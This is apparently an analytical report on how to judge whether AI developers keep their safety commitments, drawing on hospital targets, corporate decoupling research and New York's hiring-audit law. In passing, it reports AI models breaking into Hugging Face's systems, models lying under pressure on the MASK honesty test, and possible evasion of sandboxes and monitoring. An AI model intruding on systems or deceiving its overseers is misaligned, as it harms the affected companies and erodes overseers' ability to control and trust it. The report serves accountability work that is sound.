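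Other work also suggests that the targets improved care. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England was reported as waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. The shares in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, were 10%, 16% and 22%. In *Effort as Investment*, Friedman and Kelman (2007) studied temporary rewards for British hospitals and found that performance improved before, during and after the reward periods. They found little sign that hospitals had taken effort away from unrewarded aspects of care. They explain this by saying that hospitals invested in skills and organization, which would mean that the measured work helped other work. Bevan himself later defended the policy in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009), arguing that targets had brought real improvements.

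Gruber and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of a benefit to patients. They studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Hospitals then had to meet a four-hour limit for 95% of patients, and a hospital that missed this standard in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the limit, roughly twice the average payment for a visit.

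The target applied to every hospital, and no systematic records of waits existed from before it began, so the researchers had no untreated group for comparison. They had used the bunching method to predict how many patients would leave in each interval, and they extended it to predict the death rate among patients leaving shortly before four hours. They adjusted this prediction for the patients whom the target had moved into that period from later intervals, since patients who stay longer tend to be sicker.

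The observed death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, below the prediction. After a year, the reduction was about 3%. Waits fell by an average of 21 minutes among patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes among those who moved from one side of the limit to the other. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the journal version, also reports the 21-minute and 14% figures.

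Shorter waits seem to explain the lower death rate better than extra admissions do. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most serious diagnoses, and their death rate fell the most, although their admissions did not rise more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but had about the same effect on deaths.

The estimate is reliable only if staff did not choose healthier patients to hurry through. The patients they hurried were similar to other late patients in age and rate of ambulance arrival. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the estimated benefit too small if it had any effect. The estimate also doesn't measure the full change since the policy began, because the study compares hospitals under the target with the same hospitals, staff and computer systems without the incentive.

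The IFS calculates that the reduction amounts to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. That figure is as uncertain as the method used to produce it, and it applies to a time when most hospitals were meeting the target. By December 2019, only 79.8% of patients were leaving within four hours.

The four-hour target probably helped because speed is part of good emergency care. Patients with strokes or sepsis benefit from early treatment, so staff who rushed to meet the target often provided the faster care it was meant to encourage, even if they also admitted some patients unnecessarily. The target for new eye patients also rewarded speed, but the hospital met it by neglecting people who were already losing their sight. Evidence of gaming is therefore not enough to decide whether a target is worth keeping. Evaluators also need to know how much of the intended work people did to meet it and what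 they gave up.

### What carries over to AI developers

The bunching test does not work on a frontier developer's headline results because the developer may release only a few major models a year. If an honest developer's scores each have a one-in-five chance of landing in the band just below a limit, two or more out of four releases would land there about 18% of the time. Combining several companies' results helps little when they use different tests and limits. A single model score just inside a developer's own limit is only a reason to ask for more evidence.

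A single evaluation offers more data, since it can contain thousands of answers. Someone with all of them could look for odd patterns, as Jacob and Levitt did. For example, a model might fail easy questions in a dangerous subject while answering harder ones. The EU code's minimum of five random samples per evaluation is far too few for this.

The supervised retest carries over best to AI evaluation because it does not need a long history of results. The Chicago design also retested randomly chosen classes that were not suspected of cheating, and their scores fell by 2.3 points. An evaluator who repeats only the suspicious tests would not know how much scores normally change between runs.

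Ratchet effects may also occur in AI safety. A developer that expects regulators to turn this year's best practice into next year's minimum has a reason to test less thoroughly, or publish less about its testing, than it could. Bevan and Hood recommend making the method and timing of checks somewhat unpredictable, auditing the underlying data, and visiting in person.

The evidence that the four-hour target saved lives is the hardest thing to reproduce for AI safety commitments. About 2% of emergency patients died within 30 days, so Gruber and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of deaths to study. The catastrophes that AI safety commitments are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a year without one is very little evidence that a commitment is working.

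## When compliance programs become paperwork

Unlike hospital and school targets, most corporate compliance programs don't produce numbers that researchers can compare with other records. A company writes a policy, appoints an officer, trains its staff and files an annual report, and outsiders treat these steps as signs that it is controlling a risk. Sociologists and management researchers have asked since the 1970s how often such signs reflect what a company actually does. An AI developer's safety framework is the same kind of program.

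### How structures come to stand for compliance

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many formal structures because others expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A factory sets up a safety office partly because it would look negligent without one. The office gives the factory legitimacy, meaning that customers, officials and investors accept the factory as properly run. But following formal rules strictly can interfere with daily work, so organizations let their practices differ from the rules and avoid checking closely whether the two match. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They argued that it often helps an organization function and that the people involved usually act in good faith.

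An audit may not show whether a compliance program works. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors cannot watch everything a large organization does, so they examine its system of control. They check whether a procedure exists, someone signed the forms, and a manager reviewed them. Organizations respond by making their work easy to audit, which mostly means producing records of it. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer's safety committee met before every release and recorded its decisions, without knowing whether the evidence the committee saw was any good.

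Courts and regulators can also come to accept the structure as compliance. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Her later work argued that judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped write the standard they were held to. Something similar could happen in California if officials treat the frameworks from the first few years as the standard for a good one, because the statute leaves most of a framework's content to the developer.

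### Two kinds of decoupling

Research on decoupling has mostly looked at the gap between policy and practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) reconsidered the definition of decoupling and distinguished two kinds.

**Policy–practice decoupling** occurs when a company has a rule that its staff do not follow. For example, a framework might require a biology evaluation before each release, but the team might skip it.

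In **means–ends decoupling**, staff follow a rule, but this does little to achieve its goal. For example, a team might run every required biology evaluation and document it properly, but the questions are so far from real weapons work that the scores barely measure the danger.

Means–ends decoupling is harder to see because the paperwork is genuine. An investigator who suspects that an evaluation was skipped can ask for the test log. If the evaluation took place but was uninformative, the log will be complete, and the investigator has to show that the test does not measure the danger. That requires knowledge of how test scores relate to harm, which may not exist. This kind of decoupling is most common where outsiders struggle to observe practices, trace their effects and measure results. Frontier AI has all three problems, since developers test in private, nobody has established how much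 a reassuring score lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and catastrophes are too rare to measure safety by counting them. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) recommends that researchers on corporate responsibility study how companies' activities affect the environment and society, as well as whether companies carry them out.

Companies sometimes decouple policy from practice without intending to. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that companies facing identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended.

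### What the chemical industry's program changed

Public opinion of American chemical companies collapsed in the 1980s. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each year, each company assessed its own progress and submitted the result with the chief executive's signature. No outsider had to verify the assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

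In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested two predictions about this design. Optimists expected members to improve because they would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, develop shared values and exchange good methods. Skeptics expected companies with poor records to join to shield themselves from scrutiny and then do little.

The test used reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

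Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began. They then improved more slowly than non-members, a difference that was statistically significant in the main analysis. A stricter analysis compared each company only with itself over time, which removes lasting, unmeasured differences between companies. Its estimate pointed the same way but was not significant. This analysis has little statistical power because it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and most members belonged throughout. The data therefore give no sign that the program sped up improvement, and only tentative evidence that it slowed improvement.

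Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up. Someone who looked only at the industry's total could easily have credited the program, because toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox later attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others did, which would make them look dirtier in the comparison, and they may have improved in areas such as accident prevention that the emissions data don't cover. The data also cannot show which kind of decoupling occurred, since members may have ignored the codes or followed codes that required too little.

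Under the Seoul commitments, as under Responsible Care, companies choose their own thresholds and report on themselves, with no penalty for failure. But AI researchers have no equivalent of the EPA's emissions records, and King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

Certification by an outsider adds a check that Responsible Care lacked, but a certified program can still be superficial. A certificate for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, shows that a facility has the required procedures, but the standard doesn't limit pollution. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared certified facilities by how thoroughly they had built the standard into daily work. Facilities that had done this thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that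 had done it superficially.

### New York City's hiring law

The closest case involving AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

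The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

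For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

We can't conclude from these numbers that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The right-hand column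 below applies the law's requirements to each.

| Why a search finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
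| It has an audit and keeps the result private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | Not on that account |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Researchers could count the employers that visibly complied, but they could not calculate a compliance rate because no outsider knew how many employers the law covered. The study's term for this is null compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

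Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination case could cost much more, and a published low ratio might be used as evidence in one. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the published reports, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Selective publication would produce this pattern, though the data can't prove that it did.

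California's frontier AI law leaves less room for this maneuver because its coverage depends on computing power and revenue. But a developer still judges for itself whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a system card lists no additional safeguards, readers may not be able to tell whether the model is harmless or the developer interpreted its threshold generously.

### Lawful audits that reveal little

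Employers that did publish audits often complied with the law without revealing whether their hiring was biased. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. They concluded that a few of the problems came from breaking the rules, but that many audits that followed the rules were still incomplete.

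An auditor may use data pooled from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which cannot show how the tool treats anyone. For tools that give scores, the legal measure is the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, groups could score above the median at equal rates and still be interviewed at very unequal rates.

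Missing information about applicants caused more trouble than any of this. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law leaves those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change the results. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

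s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Suppose an audit shows that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, a ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 0.3, and the ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women and all advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27. The published figure of 0.9 is compatible with either. Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under an extreme assumption of this kind. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

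The study also found that 53% of audits contained at least one reported ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's figure of nine in 386, which counts individual ratios rather than audits. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If low ratios were scattered at random at the rate of nine in 386, about half of reports that size would contain at least one.

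### How the city checked

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective" for the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives a fuller account. They wrote it for DCI, a consulting firm that sells the bias audits the law requires.

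The city relied mostly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's telephone line, most never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer, so the small number of complaints was no more informative than the empty websites. DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found little non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, some involving audit quality and auditor independence. Researchers had already found published audits for all 32 companies, so this review could not have caught an employer that used a tool and published nothing.

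DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. The commitments include monitoring whether employers renew their audits each year and asking for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law does give it this power and that the city rarely used it.

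### When symbolic programs become real

Defenders of such programs argue that an empty program can be a first step toward a real one. A company that opens a safety office for show still has to hire people for it, and some of them will believe in the work. The staff keep records, colleagues get used to consulting them, and outsiders can hold the company to its published policy.

Local Law 144 offers a little support for this. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it complied by no longer using its tools for New York jobs. The researchers think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. But this evidence is self-reported and comes from very few companies, and replacing software with human judgment may not reduce discrimination.

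Responsible Care is evidence that time alone is not enough, since its members' progress did not speed up in the program's first seven years. A defender of the program told The Duke Chronicle that by 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security program with third-party verification. Industry leaders had by then publicly acknowledged disappointing results, so criticism may have contributed more to these changes than the gradual growth of staff and habits.

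In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Those that had were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

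The finding about threats seems to conflict with King and Lenox, who concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Both may be right if companies tend to promise grudgingly under a specific threat, but find a voluntary promise harder to neglect when a regulator inspects everyone. The American nuclear industry's program, which King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care, is consistent with this explanation. It had few members, they faced less competition, and the federal regulator could act on what the program found. The industry's association twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

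For frontier developers, this favors laws that give officials routine access to test records over laws that only punish a failure after someone reports it. It also gives a judge reason to be less patient with a developer that has broken earlier commitments, because in Short and Toffel's study the facilities with the worst records were among the least likely to do what they had promised.

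## Checking what the commitment requires and whether its terms moved

A judge who wants to know whether a developer kept a promise should begin by writing the promise down. Developers wrote most of these promises themselves, they interpret them when a hard case arises, and they can usually revise them. Five questions settle the terms before anyone looks at a test result:

1. What harm is the commitment meant to prevent?
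2. What exactly must the developer do, and for which models?
3. What evidence would show a breach, and who holds it?
4. Who decides what the text means?
5. Who can change the text, and would the public find out?

The answers should quote the version in force on the day of the release. A judge should keep a dated copy of it, because a later version may differ.

### One clause worked through

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table listing capability thresholds, the harm OpenAI fears at each one, and the safeguards it requires. One row covers models with "High" cybersecurity capability, such as a model that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. For these models, the table requires safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

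The column on harm describes a model that can hack and can carry out long plans without human direction, an ability the framework calls long-range autonomy. Such a model might bypass the isolated environments and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track the other risks.

OpenAI's framework requires the safeguards to meet its "High standard" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means wide use inside OpenAI, but it does not define "large-scale". An appendix lists five claims that could show the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI must establish at least one of them for every plausible route to harm. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would support with evaluations of long-range autonomy.

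OpenAI would breach the commitment if it used a High model widely inside the company without having established any of these claims. The best evidence would be the Safeguards Report, an internal document that goes to the company's Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders get a published account that OpenAI may redact or summarize. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

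The Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether the framework covers a model, and it recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but the framework gives no outsider a vote.

The same group reviews proposed amendments, and the same leadership approves them. In the 2025 version's change log, OpenAI discloses, for example, that it had given safety drills a lower priority. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first find that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

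### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released it without the required misalignment safeguards and had therefore broken California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, because the model had not shown long-range autonomy and so did not need the safeguards (Nolan, 2026).

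OpenAI had already published this interpretation in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In a note there, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

Those three words appear in the framework's column on harm, but the column on safeguards contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. But an April 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had listed the misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability with the word "probably", so at least one outside reader was unsure about the clause before the dispute.

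The two readings differ over what OpenAI must do when it is uncertain whether the model has autonomy. On the critics' reading, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy or establish one of the other claims in the appendix. On OpenAI's reading, the duty begins only when the model has autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. It also relied on expert judgment and a lack of contrary evidence. OpenAI had classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

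The system card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also disclosed that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the duty applied, OpenAI needed another basis for claiming to have met it. The card reports low rates of covert deception, but OpenAI did not argue that this satisfied the clause.

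The critics' reading fits the wording of the duty better. Whether OpenAI broke the law is unresolved, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it published its narrower reading in the same document that announced the first model the clause could apply to. An amendment some months earlier would have let outsiders judge the change before a product depended on it.

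The clause came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said the following month it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. That improvement does not establish what the commitment required in February. A judge should compare the rewritten clause with the old one, since OpenAI has said that future versions will make its narrower meaning explicit.

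### How clear the other frameworks are

Few frameworks give clear answers to the five questions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

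Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which they called the "peer ceiling". Much of what a typical framework lacks is therefore already in other companies' frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
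| Finding and modeling risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |

Many of the weaknesses correspond to one of the five questions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" about important actions such as pausing development. It was often unclear who would make the final decision. Some commitments had weakened between versions, and without a change log outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

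The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company with a weak framework may therefore comply with it more fully than a company with a strong one. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgment and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study is most useful for finding sentences that a developer could later interpret in its own favor.

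### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A numerical limit should be easier to check. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 20, 2025) says the company will accept a model for deployment if its dishonesty rate is "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK test compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The limit is part of xAI's plan for preventing loss of control over its models.

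In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI reportedly replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do.

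The sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models. The framework describes its thresholds as ones xAI "may utilize", which gives the company some room to argue, but a reader who relied on the published limit would have expected a model that lied 71.9% of the time to fail. A test of honesty in conversation may well be a poor fit for a coding tool. If so, xAI could have written an exception into the framework, which it had updated only a week before.

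xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it is almost certainly the dishonesty rate. xAI's limit applies to dishonesty, and LLM Stats' *MASK*, a leaderboard page, lists the same model at 0.51, the share that remains if 49% of the answers were dishonest. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says the company measured such behavior in line with its Risk Management Framework. The model therefore passed by one percentage point.

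### What one narrow pass can prove

A developer that adjusted a model until it just passed would get a score like 49% under a limit of 50%, but an honest developer could get the same score by chance. The score alone isn't enough to tell which happened, and a single company has too few results to test whether scores bunch just below the limit.

Chance also affects whether the model really passed. LLM Stats gives the size of the test as 1,000 questions. If each answer is an independent draw, the standard error of a 49% score is

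√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 46% to 52%. Grok Code Fast 1's score of 71.9% is far too high for chance of this kind to explain.

A model with a true dishonesty rate of 51% would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. If its developer tested four such versions and published only the best result, the chance that the published result passed would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Repeating the same questions would produce less variation, but changing the instructions given to the model could produce more.

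Three kinds of evidence would help a judge decide:

- **Repeat runs.** Several runs with the same settings show how much the score moves. If an outsider runs them, the developer cannot choose which result to publish.
- **Rejected versions.** Records of versions that failed, and of what the developer did next, can show whether it made the model more honest or only changed the test conditions. The conditions matter here because xAI gives its models a standing instruction not to deceive users, and a score obtained with that instruction may not describe the model without it.
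- **A limit set by someone else.** xAI chose both the test and the limit. If an outside body had set the limit before the model existed, nobody could suspect xAI of choosing one that it expected to pass.

Even with a secure pass, it would be unclear whether the limit serves its purpose. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Its author later added that xAI had not replied.

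The terms around the limit have also changed. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated December 31, 2025, the day before California's law took effect, so anyone judging compliance has to match each model with the framework in force when xAI released it. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records a correction to its MASK results five days after publication. Corrections are normal, and xAI deserves credit for the change log, but readers should check that the test is the same before comparing scores across these models.

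### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put a specified safeguard in place or pause. Gallagher reports that Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause development when Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds.

Gallagher quotes an explanation of the decision from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped design the original policy. Karnofsky says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky adds that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic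 couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's account deserves weight because it casts some doubt on his own company's past findings. But he had a reason to emphasize the pressure, because it helps justify dropping the pledge. His account does not show that any finding was wrong, but it suggests that an investigator should start with the cases where failing would have had the most serious consequences, as in the Chicago schools. For Anthropic, those cases are the models it placed just below a threshold when crossing that threshold could still have forced a pause.

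Pressure can also affect a framework's requirements for models that cross a threshold. OpenAI readily classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but there was disagreement over what that classification required. A judge who checks only whether developers admit to crossing thresholds would have missed that disagreement.

Openly withdrawing a promise is not compliance theater, because the developer no longer claims to be keeping it. But the old promise still applies to models that Anthropic released under it. A judge should also ask whether Anthropic can still keep its Seoul pledge under version 3.0, which in extreme cases means stopping if it cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds.

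Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Version 3.0 fits both their prediction and Anthropic's explanation that a pause by one company achieves little if the others continue, and both could be true.

### A second document for the law

Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says it is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. The law enforces this vaguer document and leaves the more detailed promises voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the company designed the document to be easy to comply with. The article includes no reply from Anthropic on this point but mentions that the company had endorsed the bill.

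OpenAI did something similar on May 28, 2026, designating its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

There are good reasons for having two documents. The Preparedness Framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's definition of catastrophic risk includes much smaller harms. The newer, legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had left out of the Preparedness Framework.

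Its duties are less specific, however. The middle tier for cyberattacks closely follows the old definition of High, but the table lists no safeguards for it. In a general section, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations that reduce risk to "acceptable" levels. It also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory and says the document covers internal use only "in some cases". If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose again, an official enforcing this document would have no equally specific clause to cite.

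A judge should therefore answer the five questions separately for each document. When a developer says it "complied with its framework", the judge needs to know which framework the developer means.

### The case for flexible rules

Supporters of letting developers write their own rules say that nobody yet knows enough to set good ones in law. According to Gallagher's summary, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. On this view, leaving the rules' content to developers is arguably a strength of California's law. Stelling and colleagues also accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain.

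Legal caution is another defense of vague wording. A research team may sincerely intend to run a difficult new evaluation before every release, but its lawyers will hesitate to promise this in a document where each failure could bring a fine. They will prefer to promise "appropriate" evaluations, which is weak evidence of how hard the team will try.

The argument that technology changes fast works best for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI wrote its clause about long-range autonomy before anyone could measure that capability well. But a developer that can rewrite its rules at any time has little excuse for leaving a known problem in the text until a product depends on it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that California's law lets companies change their plans as needed, provided they do not violate them or lie about them. The argument fails for Grok Code Fast 1, because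 the technology cannot have changed much in a week. Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because of competition, a different defense that needs evidence about rivals.

Legal caution explains the two compliance documents well, and it shows a weakness in the law. If a state penalizes developers for breaking specific promises but not for making vague ones, careful lawyers will write vague promises, even at a company that takes safety seriously.

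Gallagher points to accounting as an alternative. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that auditors check American companies against, so the companies do not write their own. A similar body for AI could revise its standards as the technology changed, which would answer much of Ball's concern, but it would need expertise now concentrated in AI companies.

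## Checking a published safety report for substance

A developer's system card is usually the main public evidence that it did the testing it promised. A reader can judge one by treating it as an argument, with a conclusion (for example, that the model gives novices little help with biological weapons) and test results that should lead to it. The checks go in this order:

1. **Check the date.** Compare the day the developer published the card with the day outsiders could first use the model, including any preview.
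2. **List the claims.** Copy each sentence in which the developer places the model below a capability threshold or calls a safeguard sufficient.
3. **Match results to claims.** Beside each claim, write the result that supports it. Some claims may have none.
4. **Look for the reasoning.** The developer should explain why a score of that size means that the risk is low.
5. **Look for the result that would have changed the conclusion,** and for any sign that the developer chose it before running the test.

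### Late and missing cards

Two releases in 2025 failed simply because their model cards came out after the models. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published the model's first card in April. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August. Google published a fuller Gemini 2.5 Pro report on June 27, and xAI has since issued cards for later models, including one for Grok 4.6 that contains a log of corrections.

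This lateness is not compliance theater, because anyone can see it. It still matters, because customers adopt the model before they can read the evidence. The date is now also a legal question in California, though a company might argue that a preview is not a release. For judging safety, it makes sense to measure the delay from the day the public could first use the model.

### Where the 2025 reports fell short

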